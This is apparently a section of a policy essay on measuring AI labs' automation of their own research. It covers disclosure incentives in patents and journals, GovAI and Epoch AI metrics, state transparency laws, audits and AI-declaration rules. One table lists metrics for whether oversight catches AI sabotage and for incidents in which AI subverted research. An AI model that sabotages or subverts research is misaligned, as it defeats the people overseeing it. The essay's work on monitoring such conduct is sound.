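The true share is the fraction of works that AI made, and the observed share is the fraction credited to AI in the records. The table uses invented figures for a lab's code.

| | True share | Disclosure rate | Observed share |
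|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Second year, if automation doubles and candour halves | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Second year, if only candour rises | 20% | 75% | 15% |

Someone who saw only the observed share would miss the doubling of automation and would mistake more candid reporting for more automation.

Under human-attribution rules, more automation could lead labs to disclose AI's help less often. A patent applicant risks little by admitting that AI ran the tests, but a great deal by admitting that it conceived the invention. Suppose a lab makes 100 inventions a year, all with some help from AI. In the first year, its engineers conceive 80 and its AI agents conceive 20. The engineers disclose AI's help with 60% of their own inventions but only 10% of the agents', so 50 inventions mention AI. A few years later, the agents conceive 60 of the 100. If the disclosure rates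 for each type stay the same, only 30 inventions mention AI. AI's share of the ideas has tripled, but someone counting disclosures would think its role had shrunk.

Researchers can correct a count if they have an independent estimate of the disclosure rate, such as the one He and Bu made for AI-written abstracts. Otherwise they can only give a range. In De Bie's sample of mathematics papers, 35% declared that AI had helped with the mathematics and 56% made no statement about AI. If the declarations were true, AI helped with the mathematics in anywhere from 35% to 91% of the papers. A later sample in which 45% declared such help would not show that AI use had grown.

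The formula also assumes that nobody exaggerates how much agents do. If managers reward automation, engineers may credit their own work to agents, and the observed share could then exceed the true one.

### Credit records and activity records

Some evidence of automation does not depend on who gets the credit. If an engineer names himself as the inventor of a method that agents devised, the inventor list is wrong, but the lab still has server logs of the agents' work and a bill for it in its accounts. Such records of activity cover agent usage, computing power, spending, staff time and the results of outside tests.

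Other figures look like records of activity but depend on how credit is assigned. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much computing power a company gives to experiments designed mostly by people and to those designed mostly by AI. The computing power comes from a log, but somebody has to decide who designed each experiment. The share of code written by AI has the same weakness, because it depends on labels like those that undercover mode removes from Anthropic employees' public commits.

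Specialists who track AI R&D automation make little use of patents or bylines. Neither Toner and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues list them among their indicators, and METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on internal data and interviews. Premise 5 is stronger for people without such access, who may have to rely on public records of credit because labs publish so few records of activity.

### GovAI's 14 metrics

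Chan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, propose 14 metrics in four groups. The last column of the table, added here, shows whether each group depends on someone crediting AI.

| Group | Metrics | Depends on credit? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks; AI's performance compared with that of people and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | No |
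| Surveys | Staff views on how much AI helps them; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Yes |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI subverted research | Only for defects, because someone must first label the work as AI's |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; uses of computing power; capital share of R&D spending; lists of what AI may do without approval | No |

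Not all of these measure automation. Some are about whether people can still supervise the research, which Chan and colleagues also wanted to know.

The capital share is the simplest to calculate. It is the percentage of R&D spending that goes to computing, and it should rise as AI systems take over work from paid staff. Suppose a lab spends $7 billion on computing and $3 billion on staff and everything else, a capital share of 70%. If it doubles its computing budget to run more agents, the share rises to 82%. But the share would also reach 82% if the price of computing doubled, or if the lab spent the extra money on training one very large model.

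Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining the capital share with a breakdown of how the lab uses its computing power. The most informative category is internal inference, which means running trained models for the lab's own staff. If internal inference grows faster than the computing power used to serve customers, the lab is probably relying more on AI in its own work, not just growing.

Software would measure how researchers spend their time by monitoring their screens and sorting what they do into activities. If researchers spend less time writing code and designing experiments, and more time instructing agents and reviewing their output, that is strong evidence of automation. The software would need privacy safeguards, and it would miss thinking done away from a computer.

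Staff numbers are easier to obtain but harder to interpret. Automation could eventually reduce the number of researchers a lab needs, but before that it may make each researcher more valuable, and the lab may hire more. A growing research staff is therefore weak evidence that people are still doing most of the work.

The survey on high-stakes decisions comes closest to recording who had the idea. Whenever staff approved something important, such as a large training run, the lab would ask them whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's involvement to protect their reputations, as the experiments on the disclosure penalty would predict.

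### Epoch AI's task list

All these metrics would be easier to interpret with an agreed list of what AI researchers do. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its entry for computer researchers is too vague to be much help. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a more detailed list of more than 60 tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Its monitoring tasks include watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge.

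Epoch AI, a research institute, rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the work, but a person directs it closely and makes the decisions. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and corrects it. The difference between 3 and 4 is close to the distinction that matters in patent law, because an engineer who supplies only a high-level request has probably not conceived the result.

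Epoch AI's ratings are outside estimates that it describes as subjective, but labs can use its categories without accepting the ratings. OpenAI used the categories to sort its agents' output in September, and other labs could publish comparable figures by doing the same.

Simply averaging the ratings would be misleading. Suppose AI has fully automated 54 of 60 listed tasks, and the remaining six involve choosing what to research. The lab is 90% automated by this count, but its people may still limit how fast research proceeds. Automating the last six tasks would add only ten percentage points, yet it could speed up research more than automating the other 54 had. Chan and colleagues warn that their metrics could miss such a jump.

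A list based on human jobs could also become outdated. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write memos, for example, if they can communicate with one another in other ways. They may also make progress by methods unlike any that human researchers use now.

### Which figures a lab could distort

Labs would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate its automation for fear of government intervention. It could sometimes do this without lying. For example, it could classify the computing power its agents use as "evaluation" instead of internal inference, survey the teams that use AI least, or publish a permission list that requires human approval for every large experiment, even if its engineers approve whatever the agents propose.

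A lab that wanted to impress investors could instead inflate the same figures. Agent usage is especially easy to inflate because it measures running time, not results.

Total spending and staff numbers are harder to falsify. Companies already compile them for budgets and taxes, and outsiders can partly check staff numbers on LinkedIn. Independent evaluators can test a lab's models, but the results will understate what AI can do inside the lab if the lab withholds its best model from them.

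The figures that are hardest to distort are the least useful for finding out where ideas come from. A capital share of 82% is possible whether people or agents thought of every experiment. Tests of AI's abilities don't show this either. In their January 2026 report, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas or setting research strategy. Even if one existed, it would measure what AI can do rather than what it did. An outsider needs testimony or transcripts to find out who thought of a particular method.

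Premise 5 is therefore weak as a claim about how much research work AI does, because outsiders could measure that without inventor lists or bylines. It is stronger as a claim about who has the ideas, because the people who could answer that are often those whose patents, reputations or promotions depend on the answer.

### Proposals to make labs report

Better metrics help outsiders only if labs publish them. Toner and colleagues found that the few existing transparency mandates did not focus on indicators of automated AI research. But they did not simply recommend a new mandate, because workshop participants disagreed about how much reporting should be compulsory and how much should be public.

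Some participants with government experience said that AI companies were already willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty could make them more cautious by giving their lawyers more control over what they share. It could also lock in measures that soon become outdated. Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give the government detailed, sensitive information and publish something more general.

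A more specific plan comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, list five types of information that labs should disclose:

- general AI capabilities and the science behind them
- AI's ability to do AI research
- the company's own automation, including staff numbers, AI usage and how often people intervene
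- how the company manages the risks, and any incidents
- the documents that set out how its models should behave

They want Congress to require disclosure of only the last two and to strengthen protections for whistleblowers. They want companies to publish the rest voluntarily, as OpenAI did in 2020 when it released details of how it had built GPT-3.

The weakness of a voluntary system is that labs can stop reporting when the figures become important. In the incentive condition, A (the value of announcing automation) can turn negative as a lab approaches a safety threshold. Such a lab would have the most to gain from silence, and outsiders could not easily distinguish it from a lab that had automated very little. Fist and colleagues do not explain why their reasons for mandatory risk reporting would not also apply to a few basic automation figures.

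The US government has tried compulsory reporting before. According to Fist and colleagues, it used the Defense Production Act in January 2024 to collect information privately from AI developers, and that September it proposed a permanent reporting rule but never finalised it.

In September, OpenAI called for a legal duty to track progress publicly, referring back to a more detailed plan it had published in June. That plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would have companies publish reports on how they track their progress towards self-improving AI, with trade secrets redacted. They would share "appropriate" measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, and CAISI-certified assessors would periodically check them.

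Under the June plan, the public might learn how OpenAI measures its automation but not the results, since the measurements and the assessors' findings would go to CAISI. The September statement seems to promise more. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the plan, because a federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. The proposal may still be sincere, and OpenAI published its own figures voluntarily.

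There are no standard measurements of research automation yet. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them urgently, and OpenAI's *AI policy window* asks governments to agree on common methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* criticises the June plan for presenting a sequence of steps as a list and leaving some of their prerequisites unstated. A duty to report automation would be hard to enforce until someone defines what to report.

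### What current laws require

Three American states have passed transparency laws for the largest AI developers. The table compares each law's requirements for models used inside the company, where AI R&D automation happens.

| Law | Internal use | Independent audit | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework; confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Not required | Protection from retaliation; anonymous internal channel |
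| New York, RAISE Act | Published safety framework | Not required | No provisions |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Published safety framework; risk summaries for the state, normally every three months | Every year from 2028 | Anonymous internal channel with monthly updates; access to a state hotline |

None of them requires a lab to report how much of its research AI does. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to summarise any assessment of "catastrophic risk" from its internal use of AI. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A lab could hand 90% of its research to agents and leave this out of its summary, provided it did not consider the automation relevant to such a risk.

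SB 53 could still apply indirectly. It forbids large developers from making materially misleading statements about how they comply with their own safety frameworks. If a lab's framework contains a threshold for automated research, the lab might break the law by misleading the public about whether it had crossed that threshold. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This exemption would probably protect a lab that chose the most convenient of several defensible estimates. For example, estimates of how much more productive researchers must become to double progress include both 40-fold and tenfold.

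California's legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the incentive condition, a smaller penalty lowers L, the loss on discovery. If announcing a speed-up would require a lab to adopt safeguards costing $100 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it from misleading the public, though the damage to its reputation might deter it.

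The law's whistleblower rules have a similar gap. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects employees who reasonably believe that they are revealing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An engineer who reported that the company had credited people with its agents' inventions would not obviously qualify. He would have a better case if the false credit had kept the lab below a safety threshold.

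New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the New York act has no whistleblower provisions and, like California's law, does not require independent audits. Both laws call for developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that developers set these commitments themselves.

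Illinois goes furthest. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. They must also publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. But the law does not set a standard for measuring automation. Auditors might examine a lab's automation figures if its safety framework depends on them, but the lab writes the framework, so it has some control over what the auditor can hold it to.

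Companies can choose to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and not to retaliate against staff who report serious risks to the authorities. Toner and colleagues found that the code, like SB 53, does little to reveal how far companies have automated AI research. They add that the AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, as an American lab could do with its research agents.

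Bills in the US Congress would add some federal duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports. Developers would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, similar to those California requires.

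The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to covering automation itself. According to Fist and colleagues, a developer would have to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This requirement would alert the government when a model first showed the ability, but would not track how much work the lab later gave the model.

Neither bill was close to becoming law by the autumn. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one congressman was still pressing in August for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

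### Trade secrets, security and rivals

Labs can reasonably object that some of this information would help their competitors, though the risk varies widely between metrics. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as having low sensitivity, the capital share as moderate, and a breakdown of computing power as high. The breakdown would reveal both a lab's resources and how productively it uses them.

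They propose letting governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide averages. But averages can hide the lab that matters most. If three labs devote 10%, 20% and 60% of their computing power to internal agents, the average is 30%, and the public cannot tell that one lab is far ahead. The government would know if it received each lab's figures.

Permission lists raise a particular security concern because they could show an attacker which actions agents can take without human review. A summary would be safer, and Chan and colleagues suggest publishing broad statements, such as whether AI may change production code on its own.

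SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A similar rule for automation figures would let labs protect secrets while preserving the evidence for a later investigation.

Fist and colleagues doubt that publishing general figures would help rivals much, because the leading American and Chinese labs probably know most of them already. They also argue that the public's interest in company-level automation outweighs its commercial sensitivity, though they would keep specific breakthroughs secret. Their case is convincing for a capital share or a count of agents' working hours, since a competitor couldn't learn how to build anything from either, but less convincing for the kind of evidence that Anthropic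 redacted from METR's assessment.

Publication could also speed up rivals by making them afraid of falling behind. OpenAI staff were worried enough about this kind of effect to ask readers which of their graphs had done more harm than good. In its June plan, the company argues instead that labs without shared measurements may race harder because they don't know where their competitors stand. Both effects are plausible, and neither OpenAI's figures nor its plan shows which is stronger.

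Outside auditors could answer some of the remaining questions without publishing anything sensitive. Suppose an auditor picks 200 changes at random from the thousands that a lab made to its training methods last year. She reads the transcripts for each change and decides whether an engineer specified the method, chose it from an agent's proposals or supplied only a goal. If agents supplied the method in 80 of them, the estimate for the whole year is 40%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. At two hours per change, the work would take one person ten weeks.

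The margin of error covers only random sampling error. The auditor could still misjudge who came up with an idea, especially if the engineer had thought of it in a conversation that left no record. A second auditor could read the same transcripts to show how often such judgements differ. The lab would also have to prove that its transcripts were complete. But the estimate would not depend on anyone's willingness to credit AI, so a rise in automation would still show up even if people became less candid about it.

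The auditor's notes would also interest rivals that wanted to challenge the lab's patents. California exempts labs' risk summaries from public records requests, but this alone does not stop a court from ordering a lab to hand over documents in a lawsuit. A lab with doubtful patents would therefore prefer to report company-wide totals and would have a reason to resist an audit of individual inventions.

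## Patent and journal rules that would make candour safe

A lab would have less reason to resist an audit of its inventions if it could not lose a patent by telling the truth about how they were made. Lawyers and researchers have proposed several changes to patent and journal rules that might achieve this. Each proposal raises three questions: whether people could still lose the benefit of a patent or publication by telling the truth, whether anyone could check what they say, and what else the change would damage.

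### Letting owners file without naming an inventor

The most detailed patent proposal comes from *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, the article in which two lawyers at Sterne Kessler describe applicants as trapped when an AI supplies the idea. The law review *IDEA* published it in August 2026. They want Congress to amend the Patent Act in three ways:

1. Replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definition of an inventor. The Federal Circuit relied on the word "individual" when it ruled against Thaler.
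2. Repeal the section that makes applicants name the inventors and makes inventors swear an oath.
3. Let any legal or equitable owner of an invention apply for the patent. (An equitable owner is someone a court would treat as the owner even without formal title.) Companies now usually apply because the inventor has assigned them the invention, which an AI cannot do.

Under these rules, the lab whose agents made training 10% cheaper could file in its own name. The engineer would not have to swear that he conceived the method, and a rival could not defeat the patent by showing that no human had conceived it. The earlier example involved a $20 million patent on a method that agents devised from a one-line goal. Without the amendments, a candid application was worth $2.2 million and one that understated the agents' role was worth $17.55 million. With them, a candid application would be worth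 $18.2 million and a silent one $18 million.

The two lawyers also argue that the Constitution allows this. A trial judge in Thaler's copyright case cited James Madison's remark about "the claims of individuals", but both appeals courts that ruled against Thaler relied on the wording of statutes, which Congress can change.

The proposal makes candour safe without requiring it. If an application had no inventor list, researchers trying to measure automation could not tell from it who or what did the work, although the lists they have now might include false names. Engineers who did conceive an invention could also lose their credit, because the owner would not have to name them.

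### Immunity for inventorship errors

Congress could instead keep the inventor rules but bar courts from invalidating a patent on the ground that an AI conceived part of the invention. The Sterne Kessler lawyers drafted such a clause, modelled on one that already protects patents whose owners failed to disclose the best way of carrying out the invention. They decided against it because it does not settle what should happen when the named person's conception was incomplete or nonexistent. They also feared that it would tempt people with no claim to inventorship to exaggerate their contributions.

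The incentive condition supports that fear. The clause would protect granted patents, but the office could still refuse an applicant who admitted that no human conceived the invention. The loss on discovery, L, would almost disappear, while r, the added risk of candour, could stay high. In the $20 million example, the value of understating the agents' role would rise slightly, to $18 million. If all the risk of candour came from examiners, a candid application would still be worth only $2.2 million.

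### Naming the AI as inventor

Ryan Abbott (2023), a law professor who represented Thaler, has long argued that a patent should name an AI as the inventor if the AI made the invention, and that the AI's owner should own the patent. He told a US Senate subcommittee that his proposal would "promote integrity and transparency" and protect the moral rights of human inventors. The moral argument is that people who take credit for a machine's work devalue the credit given to people who invent things themselves.

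This reform would leave a public record of AI's role, which owner filing alone would not. But someone would have to decide how much an AI must do to count as an inventor. *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) notes that the USPTO admitted in its 2024 guidance to having "no bright-line test" for the human contribution. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) asks whether anyone could separate a person's contribution from an AI's when the two have developed an idea together.

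South Africa's patent naming DABUS as the inventor is little evidence that DABUS conceived anything, because the country grants patents without examining them. An AI company could exploit such a system to advertise its model by naming the model as the inventor of things its engineers had invented.

### A compulsory statement of AI's role

The law could also require applicants to state what AI contributed to each claim, and prevent that statement from affecting the patent's validity. The form that Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted from Thaler works similarly, except that he added the note about DABUS voluntarily.

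Deciding how much to protect is difficult. If the law protects only the statement, a rival can read it, demand the transcripts behind it and use those in court. If the law also protects the underlying facts, courts can no longer invalidate a patent because no human conceived the invention, largely removing the human-inventor requirement. An engineer also cannot honestly state that agents devised every step and swear an oath that he is the original inventor.

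A compulsory statement would therefore work best alongside the *IDEA* amendments. These would remove the oath and the need for a human inventor, so applicants could safely tell the truth in the statement.

The statement would be easier to check if it covered events instead of percentages: what the engineer instructed the agents to do, what the agents proposed, and which steps a person added. Labs may already have this evidence. Bloomberg Law's *R&D Recordkeeping Is Best Remedy for New AI Invention Guidance* advised companies to keep updating their records of human contributions as a project progressed. The patent office could compare a random sample of statements with these records.

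Some labs would still need a penalty to keep them honest. Suppose that admitting AI's role no longer endangers the patent but costs a lab $500,000 because it brings the lab closer to a safety threshold. If the patent office audits 5% of statements and catches every false one it audits, the fine must exceed $10 million for lying to cost more than honesty on average.

### Paying for disclosure, and data deposits

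Tabrez Ebrahim, a law professor, points out that an AI's output can look like a person's invention. He worries that AI could generate many applications for things nobody has made or tested, and that these could still satisfy the rules on describing an invention. Examiners cannot reasonably be expected to spot them all. He proposes giving applicants incentives to reveal more about their use of AI, and requiring them to deposit data as an alternative form of disclosure.

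Incentives would work where a lab loses little by being candid, such as when agents only tested an engineer's idea. If agents supplied the idea, the incentives would have to be enormous to work. In the $20 million example, a lab loses $15.35 million by being candid, so a $1 million reward would not change its decision.

The data deposit addresses cases where an applicant admits to using an AI system but can't explain how it reached its answer. Other people may then be unable to repeat the process, but they could examine the deposited data. An AI lab's data may be worth more than the patent, though, and Ebrahim accepts that applicants would weigh disclosure against trade secrecy. If the aim were to measure automation, depositing the agents' transcripts for the invention would be more useful than depositing their training data, and would reveal less to competitors.

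### The case for keeping human inventors

Haochen Sun's *Artificial Intelligence Inventions* (2022) argues from three principles that the law should not recognise AI inventors. One is to consider who would control the patent. In Thaler's case that was Thaler, so recognising DABUS as the inventor would not have changed who benefited. Another is that inventors must be able to bear the legal responsibilities that come with a patent. An AI cannot bear these responsibilities, which include identifying the true inventor and describing the invention adequately.

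These are good arguments against giving an AI legal standing, but they do not count heavily against the *IDEA* amendments, because the amendments would have a company own the patent, and the company could be held responsible for what it filed.

Sun's remaining principle, that patents should leave enough knowledge free for everyone to use, is a more serious objection. In his view, the inventorship requirement keeps some inventions out of private hands. He fears that without it, AI could produce patent thickets (many overlapping patents that block later work) and supply patents to patent trolls (companies that make money by threatening to sue). The agents in the training example tested several hundred changes in a week. A lab that could patent whatever its agents devised might apply for patents on dozens of those changes, mainly to obstruct competitors.

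In *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, Arti Rai is more concerned with quality. A patent on a speculative idea from an AI could discourage the careful research needed to find out whether the idea works. Making the idea public without a patent could also discourage that research, because the person who later proves the idea may be unable to patent it.

The human-inventor rule is a poor defence against such a flood, though, because the patent office presumes that the named inventor is the real one. The rule therefore stops applicants who admit that AI did the inventing, but not a troll who puts an employee's name on every application. Stricter tests of the inventions would be a better filter. Rai suggests adjusting the rules on inventorship and obviousness to emphasise reliability, which she thinks could also preserve a role for people. If that meant giving legal weight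 to showing that an idea works, the engineer who carefully tested his agents' method might have an honest claim to the patent.

### Declaring AI use task by task

Journals have an easier problem, because authors who admit using AI are usually still credited. But many journals' disclosure forms are too vague. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had a policy on declaring AI use, but the four major societies behind many of these policies did not specify which details authors should give. They propose sorting 21 research tasks by how respondents to their survey rated them.

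| Declaration | Average rating (out of 5) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3.5 or more | Generating synthetic data; developing theoretical models or frameworks; proposing hypotheses |
| Recommended | 2.5 to 3.5 | Designing experiments; writing or editing code; drafting parts of the paper; ten others |
| Optional | Below 2.5 | Improving readability; finding literature; formatting references; suggesting a structure; suggesting a title or keywords |

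Authors would fill in a standard template, marking each mandatory task as done by AI, not done by AI, or not applicable. They would then add any recommended or optional tasks, explain how they checked the AI's work, and accept responsibility for the result. In the survey, 71% of respondents expected a statement of responsibility, but only 23% of the declarations at ICLR 2026 and 2% of those at EMNLP 2025 included one.

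Suppose two researchers want to know why a language model became worse at arithmetic after training on legal documents. An AI agent suggests that the numbered clauses caused the decline. The researchers design an experiment that removes the clause numbers, the agent writes the code, and a chatbot improves the paper's English. Without a disclosure template, the researchers could truthfully write that AI "assisted with the research and writing", and readers would not learn that the hypothesis came from the agent.

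With the template, they would have to declare that AI proposed the hypothesis. They would also state that it generated no synthetic data and that the paper contains no theoretical model. They should mention AI's role in the code and could mention its role in the English. They might add that they searched for earlier papers with the same hypothesis and that one co-author tested the code. None of this threatens their authorship, because they designed the experiment and interpreted the results.

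To hide that a hypothesis came from an AI, researchers would have to list hypotheses among the tasks it did not do. Some people who would leave out the AI's role would not lie about it in writing. But researchers could avoid choosing between disclosure and a lie by calling the AI's suggestion a "research gap", since declaring that an AI found a gap is only recommended.

The scheme has a bigger gap for AI labs. The list has no entry for running experiments, and declaring the use of AI to design them is only recommended. If a person proposed the hypothesis and agents did everything else, the authors might not be required to declare anything.

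### Listing what the AI contributed

A contributor statement can describe an AI's work without making it an author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) recommends that journals adopt a checklist like the one used at that conference. Authors rated AI's share of the work at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. The four answers ranged from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI.

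Authors chose the highest AI category at every stage for 23.3% of the 253 complete submissions and 14.9% of the 48 accepted papers. People generally did more of the early work, and AI did more of the analysis and writing. A count of AI authors could not have shown this, because every accepted paper listed an AI as first author.

The authors estimated the percentages themselves, for a conference that gave them a reason to credit AI generously. There is no agreed way to calculate what share of a hypothesis came from a model. In the arithmetic paper, the researchers could justify reporting 95% AI because the agent suggested the explanation, or 50% because they recognised it was worth testing.

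Leysen and colleagues took a simpler approach in their own paper on AI reviewers and listed tasks. They report that the core ideas were theirs and that Claude wrote the code, searched the literature and drafted the text. But they also write that Claude "helped design the experiments" and "assisted with the analysis", which is the sort of vague wording they criticise in other authors' statements.

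### What happened when the forms changed

ICLR has already adopted much of the task-based scheme. For its 2026 conference, it required authors to disclose any use of a language model, but only encouraged them to do so in a separate section. For 2027, its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* makes the section compulsory, asks for some of the same information on the submission form, and supplies a template almost identical to Mohapatra and Pruthi's. Its list of required declarations is longer than theirs and includes designing experiments, implementing methods, interpreting results and helping with proofs, but does not explicitly mention running experiments.

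Authors now seem to declare more AI use. Of the 160 papers that Leysen and colleagues sampled from the 2027 submissions, none claimed to have used no AI, and 98 (61%) reported more than help with the text, such as coding, advice on the research or work done by agents. In 2026, only 16% of ICLR's declarations mentioned writing or editing code. However, the two studies classified statements differently, and AI agents improved a great deal between the two conferences, so some of the increase probably reflects greater use.

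Evidence from publishers also suggests that how a journal asks for disclosure affects how often authors disclose. Cokyasar estimated a disclosure rate of 3.7% for engineering journals in 2025. Without Elsevier, which asks for a separate statement, the rate falls to 1.3%. At IEEE and Wiley it was 1.4%. Differences between the publishers' authors could explain some of the gap, because these figures compare different publishers, not one publisher before and after a change.

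A separate section also takes little effort and does little harm. It makes authors consider the question, but they can still paste in the same statement as everyone else.

### Keeping declarations from reviewers

Even with a good template, reviewers may mark authors down for honesty. Leysen and colleagues found that some AI reviewers do this when authors declare work by agents. They suggest that conferences require the declaration but hide it from the AI reviewer. They compare this to hiding authors' names, since a reviewer should judge the data and the code, not who produced them.

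Mohapatra and Pruthi propose the narrower step of hiding declarations of language help during review. An author who admits to using AI for translation may reveal that English is not their first language, and reviewers could hold that against them.

The strongest objection to hiding everything is that reviewers may have good reason to examine agent-run experiments more closely. *PoPETs 2027 AI Policy (Proposal)* (pylls, 2026), a draft policy for a privacy research journal, takes this side and calls for "full transparency towards reviewers" at submission. Leysen and colleagues reply that a reviewer with doubts should examine the evidence, not lower the score because of the declaration alone.

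Editors could meet both concerns by asking reviewers to score the paper before showing them the declaration. Reviewers could then ask for more checks, but would have to point to a fault in the work before lowering their score. This would not protect authors completely. Other parts of a paper can mention AI, and reviewers in Leysen and colleagues' experiment sometimes noticed that these parts contradicted the declaration. Readers will also see the declaration after publication, so an author who fears their opinion still has a reason to understate AI's role.

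### Logs and sanctions

Declarations of AI use are easier to trust if authors keep evidence of that use. A journal policy reproduced in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading in the Age of AI* lets editors ask for an author's prompts and the AI's outputs. The journal may reject or retract a paper if the author did not disclose AI use or cannot provide the outputs.

Conferences rely more on detecting AI-written text. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* explains that in 2026 ICLR could reject papers for undisclosed AI use that was extensive or careless, especially if it had led to false claims. Detectors flagged papers for people to examine, but a flag alone did not count as proof, which protects innocent authors from a detector's mistakes. But if the researchers in the arithmetic example wrote every sentence themselves, a detector would not reveal that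 the hypothesis came from the agent.

Penalties also have to target faults in the paper rather than heavy AI use, because rejecting papers for heavy use would punish the authors who admit it. Under ICLR's 2027 policy, authors risk rejection if a model introduces a substantial falsehood or plagiarism into their paper, but declaring heavy AI use does not itself trigger that penalty.

If an AI lab patents a method it also publishes, a rival can use the declaration of AI use and the logs against the patent. A journal can promise not to hold AI use against authors, but that promise does not bind a judge. Unless patent law changes too, better journal forms will make candour safe mainly for work that nobody intends to patent.

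### Answering for the claims

Mirończuk's test of responsibility is whether authors can defend their claims, an ability he calls *authorial warrant*. He argues that no declaration, however detailed, can replace it. One of the researchers in the arithmetic example could declare the AI's hypothesis perfectly but be unable to answer for the claim, because they couldn't explain why numbered clauses would affect arithmetic. The other might have forgotten to mention the AI but could still answer for the claim by defending every step.

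He suggests that when journals want evidence of responsibility, authors should confirm that they followed sound practices, such as checking sources and comparing alternative explanations. He concedes that a dishonest author could sign this as easily as any other declaration. Questioning authors live, without a model's help, would be a better test of understanding, though he notes that nobody has yet shown how well this works or how fair it would be.

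Journals that require authors to answer for their work can't make candour completely safe. If agents produced a paper and no person can defend it, such a journal should refuse to publish it once the people involved disclose this. They would then have to learn to defend the paper or publish it somewhere without that requirement.
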